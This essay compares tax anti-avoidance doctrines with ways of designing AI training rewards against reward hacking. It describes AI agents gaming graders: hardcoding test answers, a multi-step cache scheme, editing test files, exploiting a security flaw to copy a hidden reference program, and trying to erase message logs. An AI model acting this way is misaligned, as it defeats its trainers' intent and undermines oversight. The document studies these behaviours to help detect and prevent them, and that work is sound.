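# Legal anti-avoidance devices as patterns for designing AI training rewards

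## Tax avoidance, reward hacking and how training rewards work

Tax avoidance means satisfying the wording of a tax rule while defeating its purpose. Reward hacking is a similar problem in machine learning, in which a system in training earns a high score without doing what its designer intended. In both cases, someone wanted one thing, wrote down something easier to check, and then created strong pressure to satisfy what they had written. Tax law has had this problem for longer, and over more than a century legislatures, courts and tax authorities have developed devices against it, including audits, disclosure duties and doctrines for looking past the form of a transaction. People who design training rewards face many of the same choices, but a training run differs from a legal system in one respect that determines how far each device carries over.

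### Avoidance and evasion

*Introduction to tax avoidance*, the British tax authority's guidance to the public, describes avoidance as operating "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". Evasion breaks the law, usually by hiding or misstating something. Private Client Tax's *Tax Avoidance* gives the examples of leaving income off a return and inventing a deduction. Avoidance need not involve concealment or breaking the law, and HM Treasury's *Tackling tax avoidance* calls it "not in itself illegal". A scheme can still fail in court, where the British tax authority reports winning about nine in ten avoidance cases.

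Suppose an American investor in 1920 bought shares for $100 and sold them when the price fell to $70. The investor could deduct the $30 loss from gains made elsewhere and so pay less tax. If they bought the same shares back a minute later, they had a loss to deduct even though their market position had not changed. This is called a wash sale. *Exchange-Traded Funds and the Wash Sale Loophole*, by Dambra, Glover and colleagues, recounts that Congress acted against wash sales in the Revenue Act of 1921. The Senate's report on the bill referred to "fictitious exchanges". The investor really did sell the shares and hid nothing, so this was tax avoidance. Claiming the $30 loss without selling anything would have been evasion.

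### Reward hacking

*The governance misspecification problem*, an article on legal rules for new technologies, retells a well-known case from 2016 in which OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which were easier to implement. The agent ended up driving in tight circles, repeatedly collecting the same power-ups while it crashed into other boats and occasionally caught fire. It never finished the course, but it scored far more than it would have by racing.

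The article uses the case to compare law with machine learning. An AI system has an ideal specification (win the race), a design specification (collect points) and a revealed specification, which is whatever best describes how the finished system behaves. A legal rule likewise has a purpose, a text, and the effects the text has once officials interpret and enforce it. Problems arise when the text or the points don't represent the aim well.

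In a plainer programming example, a designer asks a language model for a function that sorts any list of numbers, and tests the result on five particular lists. The model can pass every test by writing a function that sorts, or by writing one that recognises those five lists and returns stored answers without sorting anything.

Returning the stored answers is an exploit, meaning a particular way of reward hacking. Researchers call the model in training the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including every action and output, and the grader is whatever turns that record into a reward (here, the five tests). Reward hacking is broader than avoidance because its definition depends only on what the designer intended. It includes returning stored answers, which resembles avoidance, and altering test files that the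 instructions had put off limits, which looks more like evasion.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by when their content is decided. "Speed limit 55" is a rule because the lawmaker decided its content in advance. "Drive safely" is a standard because an official decides what it requires when judging what a particular driver did. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice as a matter of cost. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to use, both for people working out how to act and for adjudicators who later judge what they did.

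So the number of cases matters a great deal. Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 100 to write and 10 to apply. The standard is cheaper below 100 cases, and the rule is cheaper above that. Speeding suits a rule because it happens all the time, but a rule for odd conduct that turns up once a decade wouldn't be worth the cost of drafting. Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A rule can be as short as a number on a sign or run to forty pages, as long as its content was set beforehand.

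A test suite is a rule in this sense. A language model that reads the finished program and decides whether it does what the user asked (a model judge) applies a standard. Tests are less expensive to run, which matters because training involves an enormous number of attempts. But a rule's boundary is fixed, so people or models can adopt conduct that falls just outside it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then turned to missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, which on the treaty's wording did not count as being in orbit. Legal theorists call such a rule underinclusive. For this reason, legislatures often back up their rules with a standard, such as a general anti-abuse clause that denies the benefits of schemes that no specific rule covers.

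### How a reward changes a model

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning adjusts them by trial and grading. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, one round goes like this:

1. The policy makes several attempts at the same task.
2. The grader gives each attempt a reward.
3. The training program averages the rewards in the group and subtracts that average from each attempt's own reward. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
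4. The program adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less so.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) used a GRPO variant with exactly this subtraction. The original GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which changes the size of an advantage but not its sign, and the sign determines whether training reinforces the attempt.

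Suppose an agent writes code and receives a reward of 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time, and an exploit always passes. If a share p of attempts use the exploit, the average reward is p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.6p. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, so it is 0.6(1 − p) for an exploit attempt and averages −0.6p for honest attempts, counting both successes and failures.

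| Share of attempts using the exploit | Average reward | Advantage of a passing attempt | Advantage of a failing attempt | Average advantage of honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.46 | +0.54 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
| 50% | 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| 90% | 0.94 | +0.06 | −0.94 | −0.54 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | none fail | none left |

An honest success and an exploit earn the same advantage, because the tests give both a reward of 1. Honest attempts become less common relative to exploits only because some of them fail, and this shift begins as soon as any exploit appears in the group. The exploit spreads slowly while it is rare, because there are few such attempts to reinforce, and then spreads faster. Training cannot favour the exploit until the policy has produced it at least once. When every attempt is an exploit, every advantage is zero, so the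 reward does nothing to move the policy back towards honest work.

### Anticipation and reinforcement

Law works mostly because people anticipate a sanction. A speeding fine has its main effect on drivers who never pay one: they know it exists, guess how likely the police are to catch them, and slow down. (The division isn't perfectly clean, since taxpayers also repeat whatever worked last year.)

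A reward acts on attempts that the policy has already made and the grader has scored. Step 4 makes the high-scoring attempts more probable, whether or not the policy predicted the score or represented the reward at all. When Liu and colleagues tested their policy on pairs of plans, it could not reliably predict which plan their grader would score higher, yet training still steered it towards high-scoring plans. This evidence is suggestive at most, because they ran the test for another purpose, to check that the policy was exploiting the rules and had not simply learned what the grader tends to score highly.

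Legal penalties can deter people mainly through threat, even when officials seldom impose them. Training rewards lack this kind of deterrence because a penalty, however severe, changes a model's weights only when it is applied to an attempt. An exploit that the grader misses is reinforced in full. Any device borrowed from law has to account for this difference.

A rule can also influence a language model through a second channel, because the model can read it. An instruction in the task description not to special-case the tests can change what the model writes straight away, with no update to the weights. This is closer to how law acts on people, and a warning might deter the model this way even if nobody enforced it. The two channels can also work against each other. If attempts that violate the instruction pass more often than attempts that follow it, each round of training makes violations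 a little more likely.

This changes Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards. In law, standards are expensive partly because people must guess in advance how an adjudicator will rule. In reinforcement learning, nobody has to guess, because the policy being trained encounters both rules and standards as grades on finished attempts, though the designer still has to pay for the judging.

### Why patching each exploit is not enough

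The obvious response to an exploit is to find out how it works and patch the rule, as US lawmakers did with the wash sale ban of 1921. Its later wording, in the U.S. Code (2010), generally denies a deduction for the loss if the taxpayer acquires "substantially identical" securities within 30 days before or after the sale. Investors now sell one exchange-traded fund (a basket of securities that trades like a single share) and buy another with nearly the same basket. Dambra and colleagues estimate that tax-sensitive institutions have swapped about $417 billion between such funds since 2001, including $106 billion in 2022. The figure is rough because they inferred the trades from quarterly holdings and counted two funds as near-identical when their returns had a correlation of at least 99%. The US tax authority has never ruled on what "substantially identical" means, and advisers disagree about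 whether the ban covers these swaps.

One problem in law is that corrections are slow. In his 2020 essay *Hacking the Tax Code*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier compares loopholes to software vulnerabilities and avoidance schemes to exploits, and asks what patching a tax code would involve. A typo in a 2017 statute left bereaved military families with surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but correcting even an error like this takes a new act of Congress, where any tax bill is contentious.

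A team training a model can change its grader in an afternoon, but blocking one exploit does not remove the advantage of others. Suppose the designer of the coding task blocks the first exploit, so that attempts using it score 0. Their advantage turns negative, and training eliminates them. Any second exploit that always passes then has the same advantage of 0.6(1 − p), because honest work still succeeds only 40% of the time. If honest work succeeds with probability h, the advantage is (1 − h)(1 − p), so training favours exploits most on tasks where honest work seldom succeeds.

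Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a more general argument. They model the quality of a piece of work as having N dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only K, and the agent as having limited effort to divide among them. A covered dimension has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w and an uncovered one only (1 − λ)w, where w is how much the designer cares about the dimension, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ (between 0 and 1) is how far behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designer's real aims. The uncovered dimensions are therefore always undervalued compared with what the designer wants, and the agent shifts effort away from them. A patch raises K by one, but the result holds as long as K is below N. Because tools interact in pairs, the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, so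 an evaluation budget that grows more slowly than that covers a shrinking share of them.

The proof requires only that the model behave as if it were maximising something, whether or not it does so deliberately. It does not establish how large the remaining distortion is. The distortion could be minor if λ is small or the uncovered dimensions matter little, and a good patch could shrink it further.

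Liu and colleagues built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems that provides evidence on how patching goes in practice. Thirty-two come from real regulations, covering subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, where people had found loopholes and institutions had later closed them. The researchers removed the fixes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in invented worlds.

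The policy, an open model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the regulation and the scoring criteria and wrote a plan in ordinary prose, with no instruction to look for loopholes. A second language model translated the plan into actions, worked out their consequences under fixed dynamics, and scored the result. Plans that violated a patch from an earlier round received no reward. The others received more reward for ranking higher in their group and for beating the best score so far. After each round, the system wrote a new patch for every successful exploit and added it to the text the policy would read next.

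On the 32 historical systems, the trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that institutions had closed, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched a real fix. Four other open models, trained the same way, rediscovered between 46% and 52% of the loopholes. A language model did the matching and agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

Training accounts for only part of the 61.25%. With frozen weights, the same model found 53.75% when sampled many times in a single pass and 42.81% when it read the growing list of patches between rounds. Much of the ability to find loopholes was therefore present before training, and some of it may be memory, since these loopholes are publicly documented. In the invented worlds, where memory should help less, single-pass sampling found 60.60% of the planted loopholes and the trained policy found 52.10%. Training had its clearest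 lead on the real regulations, which each have several loopholes, so the search can continue after a patch closes the first. Heavier penalties mostly delayed the first discovery.

When Liu and colleagues extended five of the historical runs from 10 rounds to 100, new loopholes kept accumulating throughout despite the patches, with 65 in the airline-ticket system, 64 in the pharmaceutical-patent system and 12 in the system modelled on basketball's salary cap. Scores peaked early in most runs, and in four of the five the pass rate in the last round was 0%, so the accumulated patches were evidently blocking the policy's plans. The pass rate alone is not enough to tell whether they would also have blocked an honest plan. In the patent and credit-card runs, the later plans kept the same underlying scheme and changed their phrasing to fit the newest patch. Many of the patches had banned the visible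 form of an exploit but left its mechanism in place.

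## Judging substance over form by verifying outcomes

Courts can avoid the weakness of the SocioHack patches by ignoring a transaction's form and taxing what actually happened. American judges trace this approach to a 1935 Supreme Court decision, and Congress added a version of it to the tax code in 2010. The equivalent in AI training is a grader that checks whether the finished work does what the designer wanted, regardless of its score on the visible tests.

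### Gregory v. Helvering

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another firm. In 1928 she wanted to sell those shares and keep the proceeds. If her company had handed them over to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But shareholders could receive stock tax-free as part of a corporate reorganization, so Gregory set up a new corporation and had her company transfer the shares to it, in exchange for stock issued to her. Six days after creating the corporation, which did nothing else, she dissolved it and took the shares. She then sold them and reported a capital gain, which the law taxed more lightly than a dividend.

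The Supreme Court ruled against Gregory even though each step of her transaction fitted the statute's definition of a reorganization. In *Patel v. Commissioner*, a recent US Tax Court opinion, Jones (2025) recounts that the justices accepted a taxpayer's right to reduce taxes, or avoid them altogether, by means the law permits. Gregory lost because the transaction was "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization", not because she wanted to pay less. Congress had written the exemption for companies that reorganize a business, and Gregory had only moved shares from a company she owned to herself.

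The Court looked at where the shares began and ended, and at whether the corporation in between had done any business. If it had instead added a detail to the definition, such as a minimum lifespan for new corporations, the next taxpayer would have kept the corporation alive a little longer.

In *Knetsch v. United States* (1960), the Court later denied an interest deduction because the taxpayer stood to gain nothing of substance except the deduction. But in *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978), it upheld a deal that also saved tax, because business and regulatory realities had shaped the arrangement.

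### The test in section 7701(o)

Lower courts turned these cases into two questions, one about the transaction's effects and one about the taxpayer's reasons, but they disagreed about how to combine them. Some required good answers to both, some accepted either, and others treated them as factors to weigh. In 2010 Congress settled the matter in section 7701(o) of the tax code. A transaction now has economic substance only if it meets both of these requirements:

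- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax effects.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it, again apart from those effects.

A wash sale would fail on both counts, since it leaves the portfolio unchanged and has no reason except the deduction.

In *Patel*, an eye surgeon named Sunil Patel set up two small insurance companies, and his businesses deducted the premiums they paid to them, which totaled just over $4.5 million over the years in dispute. During those years the businesses kept buying commercial insurance against many of the same risks, for between about $68,000 and $106,000 a year. Part of the money paid to Patel's insurers went to a reinsurer and came back within a year. The Tax Court held that the arrangement lacked economic substance, which also exposed the Patels to a special penalty.

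### When the test applies

Section 7701(o) applies only when the economic substance doctrine is "relevant" to a transaction, and courts must decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the section. Some such threshold seems necessary, because people who move savings into a tax-favoured account may have no reason except tax, and Congress wanted them to do it. The House committee that reported the bill listed several kinds of transaction that the doctrine was not meant to reach.

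In *Patel*, decided in November 2025, the Tax Court held that whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant is a separate question from whether a transaction meets the doctrine's two requirements, because otherwise the word "relevant" would add nothing to the statute. The judges looked at where courts had used the doctrine before, found insurance cases, including one about a company that insured its own parent, and concluded that the doctrine was relevant.

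In April 2026, a federal appeals court took a broader view of the economic substance doctrine. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, had used a multi-step plan to claim a $2.4 billion deduction through a gap in the 2017 tax reform. The refund at stake was $110 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026). The company admitted that its first three steps lacked economic substance, but argued that it had complied with the code's literal terms and that this was enough. Two of the three judges disagreed, holding that the doctrine is relevant whenever taxpayers use the code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress" (quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Liberty Global and the Economic Substance Problem*, 2026).

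The full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026) in August 2026. Judge Eid's dissent from that order, which two other judges joined, objects that the majority's approach leaves too much to courts and the government and gives taxpayers too little clarity. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026) summarises a similar complaint that business groups had made earlier. They feared that tax officials would have unlimited discretion to attack routine transactions that comply with the code. On the other side, Jack Townsend, who writes the Federal Tax Procedure Blog, argues in *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) that the statute refers to the same doctrine courts had always applied, so the older case law determines whether the doctrine applies and the word "relevant" adds no further requirement.

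The majority's reading makes relevance depend on what Congress intended, which is usually what the parties dispute. The Tax Court's reading is more predictable where precedents exist, but helps less with a scheme unlike any the courts have seen. Neither reading has prevailed. In May 2026 the Tax Court applied the doctrine to another owner's small insurance company and again discussed relevance, as the Federal Tax Procedure Blog reported.

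### Hidden tests, fresh inputs and counterfactual checks

A designer can build a substance check in stages for the sorting example, where the exploit is to store the answers to the five visible lists.

The simplest stage is a set of hidden tests. The designer writes more lists, keeps them where the policy can't read them, and runs the finished function on them too. A function that only contains five hardcoded answers fails. But the hidden lists are the same for every attempt, so a single leak spoils them for the rest of training.

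The grader reduces that risk by generating new random lists after the policy has submitted its function. It needs no answer key for sorting, because it can check that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. If a function is right on a share q of the lists the generator produces, it passes k independent tests with probability qᵏ. A function that is right 90% of the time passes ten tests with a probability of about 35%, and fifty tests with a probability of about 0.5%. The stored-answer function has a q close to zero, so one new list will normally expose it. A subtler fault can go undetected through many tests if the generator hardly ever produces the input that triggers it, such as an empty list.

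In a counterfactual check, the designer changes the suspected loophole, holds everything else fixed and sees whether the attempt still succeeds. If a function may be using stored answers for the five visible lists, the designer can swap in five other lists and run the same function again. If the suspected loophole is in the task itself, such as an answer left in a file, the designer has to alter the file and have the policy attempt the task again. Comparing two attempts by the same policy is a noisier test than running one finished program twice.

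The stored-answer function can be judged like a taxpayer's transaction. Apart from the score, it leaves the user hardly better off, since it can sort only five lists whose answers the designer already had. It therefore fails the requirement of a meaningful change in position, and testing it on new inputs is enough to prove this. Its purpose is a little harder to judge, because programmers often store results for a good reason, to avoid computing them twice. But they normally put such a table in front of code that can work out everything else, and this function has no such code. It's hard to think of any purpose for it except passing the tests.

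A small change to the submission separates the two requirements. Suppose the function sorts every list correctly but also stores the answers to the five visible tests. It passes any fresh test, and the user has a working function. The stored answers may have been meant to save time, or to pass the visible tests even if the sorting code had a bug, but the outputs are the same either way.

### Evidence from planted loopholes

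Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used counterfactual checks to label exploits, then tried to detect the exploits without those checks. They trained small open models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, on mathematics and programming problems in which they had planted loopholes. Some loopholes were in the prompt, which revealed the answer (disguised as a problem number in the mathematics problems). Others were in the grader, which accepted a class of wrong answers as well as the right one.

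The researchers counted a response as an exploit if it earned the reward only while the loophole was there. To test a response, they removed the loophole. Where the prompt contained the answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. They considered this stricter than deleting the hint, because a model that relies on the hint will answer wrongly even on a problem it might have solved alone. Where the loophole was a flaw in the grader, they scored the response again with a correct grader.

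This method works only for loopholes the researchers already know about, but their detector, TRACE, can be used without that knowledge. It relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than solving the problem. TRACE cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, forces an answer at each, and records the average reward. A model that solves the problem tends to earn the reward only near the end of its reasoning, while one that copies an answer can earn it almost immediately. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. The researchers flagged responses that scored above the model's average score before training.

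The TRACE paper compared its method with a monitor, a larger language model that read the full reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. Both were scored on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cheating caught with the share of flags that are correct. In one comparison, a model trained with hints was given some problems with hints and some without. TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, against about 0.7 for the monitor, and 0.6 in programming, against less than 0.1. The monitor did badly because the reasoning looked legitimate. In one example, the model reached a wrong answer and then "corrected" itself to match the hint.

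TRACE also helped find a loophole. In a run where about a quarter of the problems contained hints, the researchers sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score. A language model compared the groups and identified the planted problem numbers as the difference. Grouping the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead did not reveal the loophole.

These loopholes were simple, though, and the threshold depends on the model not having exploited anything before training. TRACE also needs written reasoning to cut short, and the smallest model learned to exploit the faulty programming grader without writing any. Wang and colleagues expect that penalizing high TRACE scores would teach models to hide the shortcut until the end of their reasoning, but they did not test this. The assumption about effort also has limits. When Wang and colleagues turned the hint into a small calculation, models took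 longer to learn the exploit but still ended up with nearly full reward.

### Cheating in agent evaluations

Outside planted experiments, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, looked for cheating in its own records of agent evaluations, which are tests where a model uses tools over many steps. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting the gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

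Successful cheating was mostly rare. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, models found answers online in 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs, they looked up later versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and gamed the tests in 0.2%. But the rate was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a specified security flaw. A language model searched the logs, and people confirmed the successful cases it found. It may have missed others, so these rates are lower bounds. They describe models from 2025 and earlier.

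Failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones, according to CAISI. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't affect their scores because the grader restores those files before running them. A low rate of successful cheating may therefore reflect the grader's design as much as the models' behavior. In training, even a 0.1% success rate would be enough to start reinforcing an exploit.

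CVE-Bench also exposed a weakness in checking outcomes. In some tasks the agent had to use the specified flaw to make a server stop responding, and the scoring program checked whether the server had stopped. Some agents overwhelmed the server by other means. It did stop responding, so checking the outcome again would have confirmed the score. CAISI changed its instructions to cover the method, so that producing the effect without using the flaw counts as a failure.

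### A correct answer by the wrong route

The clearest example comes from OpenAI, which reviewed its training records after agents under evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a security flaw that let it write files into the environment holding the original, used it to access the program, and copied the program exactly into its submission. The grader gave the submission a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour.

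Hidden tests would not have helped, because the submission was the reference program and would give the right output on any input the designer chose. It was a working library, but the designer wanted a policy that could write one, and the reward instead trained the policy to break into the place where the answer was stored.

If someone suspected the problem, a counterfactual check could reveal it. The designer would close the flaw and let the policy try again. One failure would be weak evidence, because if honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, an honest policy fails a single rerun 60% of the time. It fails ten in a row only about 0.6% of the time, so ten straight failures would be fairly good evidence. On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, ten straight failures happen about 60% of the time, and the designer would need about 90 reruns to bring that below 1%. Exploits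 also have the largest advantage on these harder tasks. However many reruns the designer does, they measure what the policy can do without the flaw and don't establish how it produced the original submission.

TRACE might not help either. The agent had to find and exploit a security flaw before it could copy anything, so it didn't take an easy shortcut in the ordinary sense.

### What a purpose requirement would add

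A purpose requirement would let the grader reject this submission even though it works. The grader would need evidence about how the agent produced the work, and *Patel* shows what such evidence can look like. The judges read emails in which the surgeon's assistant asked for the maximum that could go into the insurance company. They found that an adviser had written the business plan to justify a decision Patel had already made. Nobody had checked whether the businesses needed the insurance or what the same cover would cost elsewhere.

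An agent leaves similar material in its trajectory: the files it opened, the commands it ran and the reasoning it wrote. Actions are usually the better evidence. In the copied-library case, a log of files written into the forbidden environment would be enough to reject the attempt, whatever the agent was thinking. Written reasoning can be more like Patel's business plan, as the "corrected" answers in the TRACE experiments show. But it can still be useful evidence, since OpenAI found that its models were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the automated graders. Some also tried to erase or alter their message logs. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the records that its graders and monitors used, which is a good reason to keep those records out of the agent's reach.

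"Purpose" can mean the taxpayer's purpose, as in Section 7701(o), or that of Congress, which the *Liberty Global* majority looked to when it decided whether the doctrine was relevant. For evaluations, CAISI's *Background* gives priority to the task writer's purpose, because a violation of the evaluator's intent spoils the measurement regardless of the model's intent. The same seems right for most training rewards, since an update reinforces a forbidden route whether or not the policy identified it as forbidden. Designers therefore have to decide which routes to forbid, and often they haven't. A policy asked to sort a list might call the programming language's built-in sorting function, which would please most users but not a designer who wanted to train the writing of algorithms. OpenAI concedes that it often wants an intelligent agent to find hidden efficiencies, which makes the boundary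 hard to draw.

The dispute over relevance also arises in training. A grader that examines how every attempt reached its result will sometimes reject good work for being unusual, but one that examines only attempts resembling known exploits will miss new exploits.

### The costs of checking substance

Sorting is unusually easy to verify. For many tasks, someone must first work out the right answer, or at least write tests that capture what a right answer would do, and a counterfactual check can require dozens more attempts. Reading trajectories also takes time. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes manual review as potentially too slow to be practical, and recommends using language models to narrow down what people read. The models became more reliable reviewers when CAISI gave them the intended solutions, so whoever writes the task has to supply those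 as well.

Agents can also find answers that were meant to be hidden. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file left within their reach. Other evaluators found agents reading the history of a code project, which contained later fixes to the bugs they were supposed to solve. The usual remedies are to delete such files, cut off internet access and keep some tests away from the agent. But agents also use the internet to install software and read documentation. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline but allows access to approved sites for security tasks.

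Hidden tests are sometimes wrong. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after it found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it chose to audit. In training, a test that rejects correct work wastes an attempt and also increases the advantage of exploits. Suppose flawed tests reject half of all correct programs, so that honest work passes 20% of the time instead of 40%. An exploit that always passes then has an advantage of 0.8(1 − p) instead of 0.6(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts using it. Copying the reference program is likely to be such an exploit, because designers often build tests from that program's outputs. An independent solution can fail these tests because it differs in a detail the task never specified, while the copy passes.

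Courts can correct mistakes of this kind by hearing evidence, but they take years. In November 2025, the Tax Court issued the third opinion in the Patels' case, deciding the penalties on their tax returns for 2013 to 2016. Liberty Global carried out its transactions in 2018 and was still asking for a rehearing in 2026. A training program needs a reward before its next update, so most attempts will get whatever check a machine can finish in that time.

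## Judging a series of steps as one transaction

Each step of Evelyn Gregory's plan complied with the statute, but she lost because the Supreme Court looked at what the steps achieved together. Courts now do this under the step transaction doctrine, which lets them treat formally separate steps as one transaction and tax the result. The Tax Adviser's *step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only for the tax consequences. A court can disregard or rearrange those stops. Long agent tasks raise the same problem, because a reviewer can approve hundreds of actions one by one and miss what they achieve together.

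### Three tests for joining steps

Courts have used three tests to decide whether a series of steps counts as one transaction. The strictest is the binding commitment test, from *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), which treats a step as the first of a series only if there was a commitment to take the later ones. A telephone company called Pacific was splitting off part of its business into a new corporation. Shareholders could receive the new stock tax-free if Pacific distributed at least 80% of it. Pacific offered them about 57% in 1961, at a discount, and the remaining 43% in 1963. The Gordons, who bought stock in the first offering, argued that the two offerings formed one tax-free distribution. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Pacific had told shareholders that it expected to offer the rest within about three years but hadn't committed itself to doing so.

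Under the end result test, a court joins steps that the parties planned from the start to reach a particular outcome. The Court of Claims applied it in 1969 to the sale of Tenco, a coffee company. Quimbee's *King Enterprises v. United States* recounts that Tenco's shareholders sold their stock to Minute Maid for cash, notes and Minute Maid stock, and that Minute Maid later merged Tenco into itself. No contract required the merger, so the binding commitment test would have treated it as separate from the sale. According to LexPlug's *King Enterprises, Inc. v. The United States*, the court joined the two because Minute Maid had planned the merger in advance, and the combined transaction qualified as a reorganization.

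The mutual interdependence test joins steps if one would have been "fruitless" without the others (California Tax Lawyer, 2002). In *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, landowners gave a conservation group options to buy three parcels below market value and claimed charitable deductions for the discount. The tax authority argued that the three transfers were interdependent. The Tax Court found that the group could have bought any parcel without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided, and allowed the deductions. This test might also have separated the steps in the Tenco case, since Minute Maid could have profited from owning Tenco without merging it.

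Most courts consider the binding commitment test too rigid and seldom apply it. A taxpayer could defeat it by planning every step without signing a contract for any of them.

Joining steps doesn't automatically hurt the taxpayer. The Gordons and King Enterprises both wanted the court to combine the steps, but the government uses the doctrine too. In an appeals case reprinted by Tax Notes, the government treated a reported sale of a subsidiary's assets as a liquidation of the subsidiary, which denied the parent company a deduction for a loss of about $2.35 million. Deciding which steps to judge together is therefore separate from deciding whether they were abusive.

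### Five harmless actions

Suppose a program charges too little for delivering heavy parcels, and a designer asks an agent to fix it. The visible tests contain 20 heavy parcels and their correct charges. The agent does five things:

1. It reads the tests to see what the correct charges are.
2. It saves the 20 parcels and their charges in a file of worked examples, as documentation.
3. It adds a cache (a store of earlier results) so that the program needn't calculate the same charge twice.
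4. It makes the program load saved results into the cache when it starts.
5. It chooses the worked examples as the file to load.

The program now passes every visible test by looking up the answers, but it still undercharges for other heavy parcels. A reviewer who sees one action at a time has little reason to object. Programmers often read tests, write documentation and add caches, and loading the worked examples can't make any charge wrong because the examples are correct. If each acceptable action scores 1 and each unacceptable one scores 0, the agent gets five out of five. A reviewer who reads the whole record and asks whether the agent fixed the program would give it 0.

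We can apply each legal test to the agent's log. Under the binding commitment test, the actions count as one transaction only if an early action made the later ones unavoidable. Here the agent could have stopped at any point and corrected the formula, so the actions stay separate. This test would miss nearly every scheme, because agents rarely bind themselves to anything, except perhaps by scheduling a command to run later.

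For the end result test, the reviewer would look for signs that the agent intended the actions to produce this outcome from the start. A written plan would be good evidence, but the agent may not have written one. It may also have discovered the shortcut only after adding the cache for an ordinary reason.

A reviewer can establish mutual interdependence more easily, by undoing one action at a time and checking whether the tests still pass. They fail if any one of the worked examples, the cache or the loading step is removed. But the reviewer has to specify what purpose an action would be fruitless for without the others. The cache might save the user time whatever else the agent did, but it doesn't help earn this reward unless the agent also fills it with answers.

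The steps of honest work also depend on each other. An agent that corrects the formula has to find the right file, edit it and save it. The interdependence test identifies which actions to read together, but the reviewer still has to judge the result. Reading the actions together can also keep the reviewer from marking down a good attempt. An agent might switch off a failing check while it looks for a bug and switch it back on afterwards, which looks bad only if the reviewer stops reading halfway.

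### Which actions get reinforced

Rewarding the final result, scoring each step and judging the whole trajectory give credit to different actions. Suppose the policy makes ten attempts at the delivery task. Four fix the program honestly, four try and fail, and two use the cache scheme. One of the four honest fixes also adds a cache, for speed.

If the reward is 1 for passing the visible tests, the group's average is 0.6. In basic GRPO, every action in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so each action in the scheme gets +0.4. If a reviewer instead reads each full record and gives a reward of 1 only for an honest fix, the average falls to 0.4 and each action in the scheme gets −0.4.

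| Action | Attempts that contain it | Average advantage with visible tests | Average advantage with a whole-record verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the tests | All ten | 0 | 0 |
| Adding a cache | Two schemes, one honest success | +0.40 | −0.07 |
| Loading the worked examples | Two schemes | +0.40 | −0.40 |

Judging the whole record together discourages the scheme, but it also slightly discourages caches, which are often a good idea. Reading the tests is neither encouraged nor discouraged, because it occurs in every attempt. An innocent action is discouraged when it appears mainly in penalized attempts, and more attempts will correct this only if some of them use the action honestly and succeed.

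Step scores could avoid this side effect. If an agent makes nine good edits and one disastrous one, a step reviewer can penalize only the disaster. But if the reviewer approves every action in the delivery task, all ten attempts get the same scores, so the scores don't favor the honest fix. Adding the test result to the step scores would restore the scheme's advantage.

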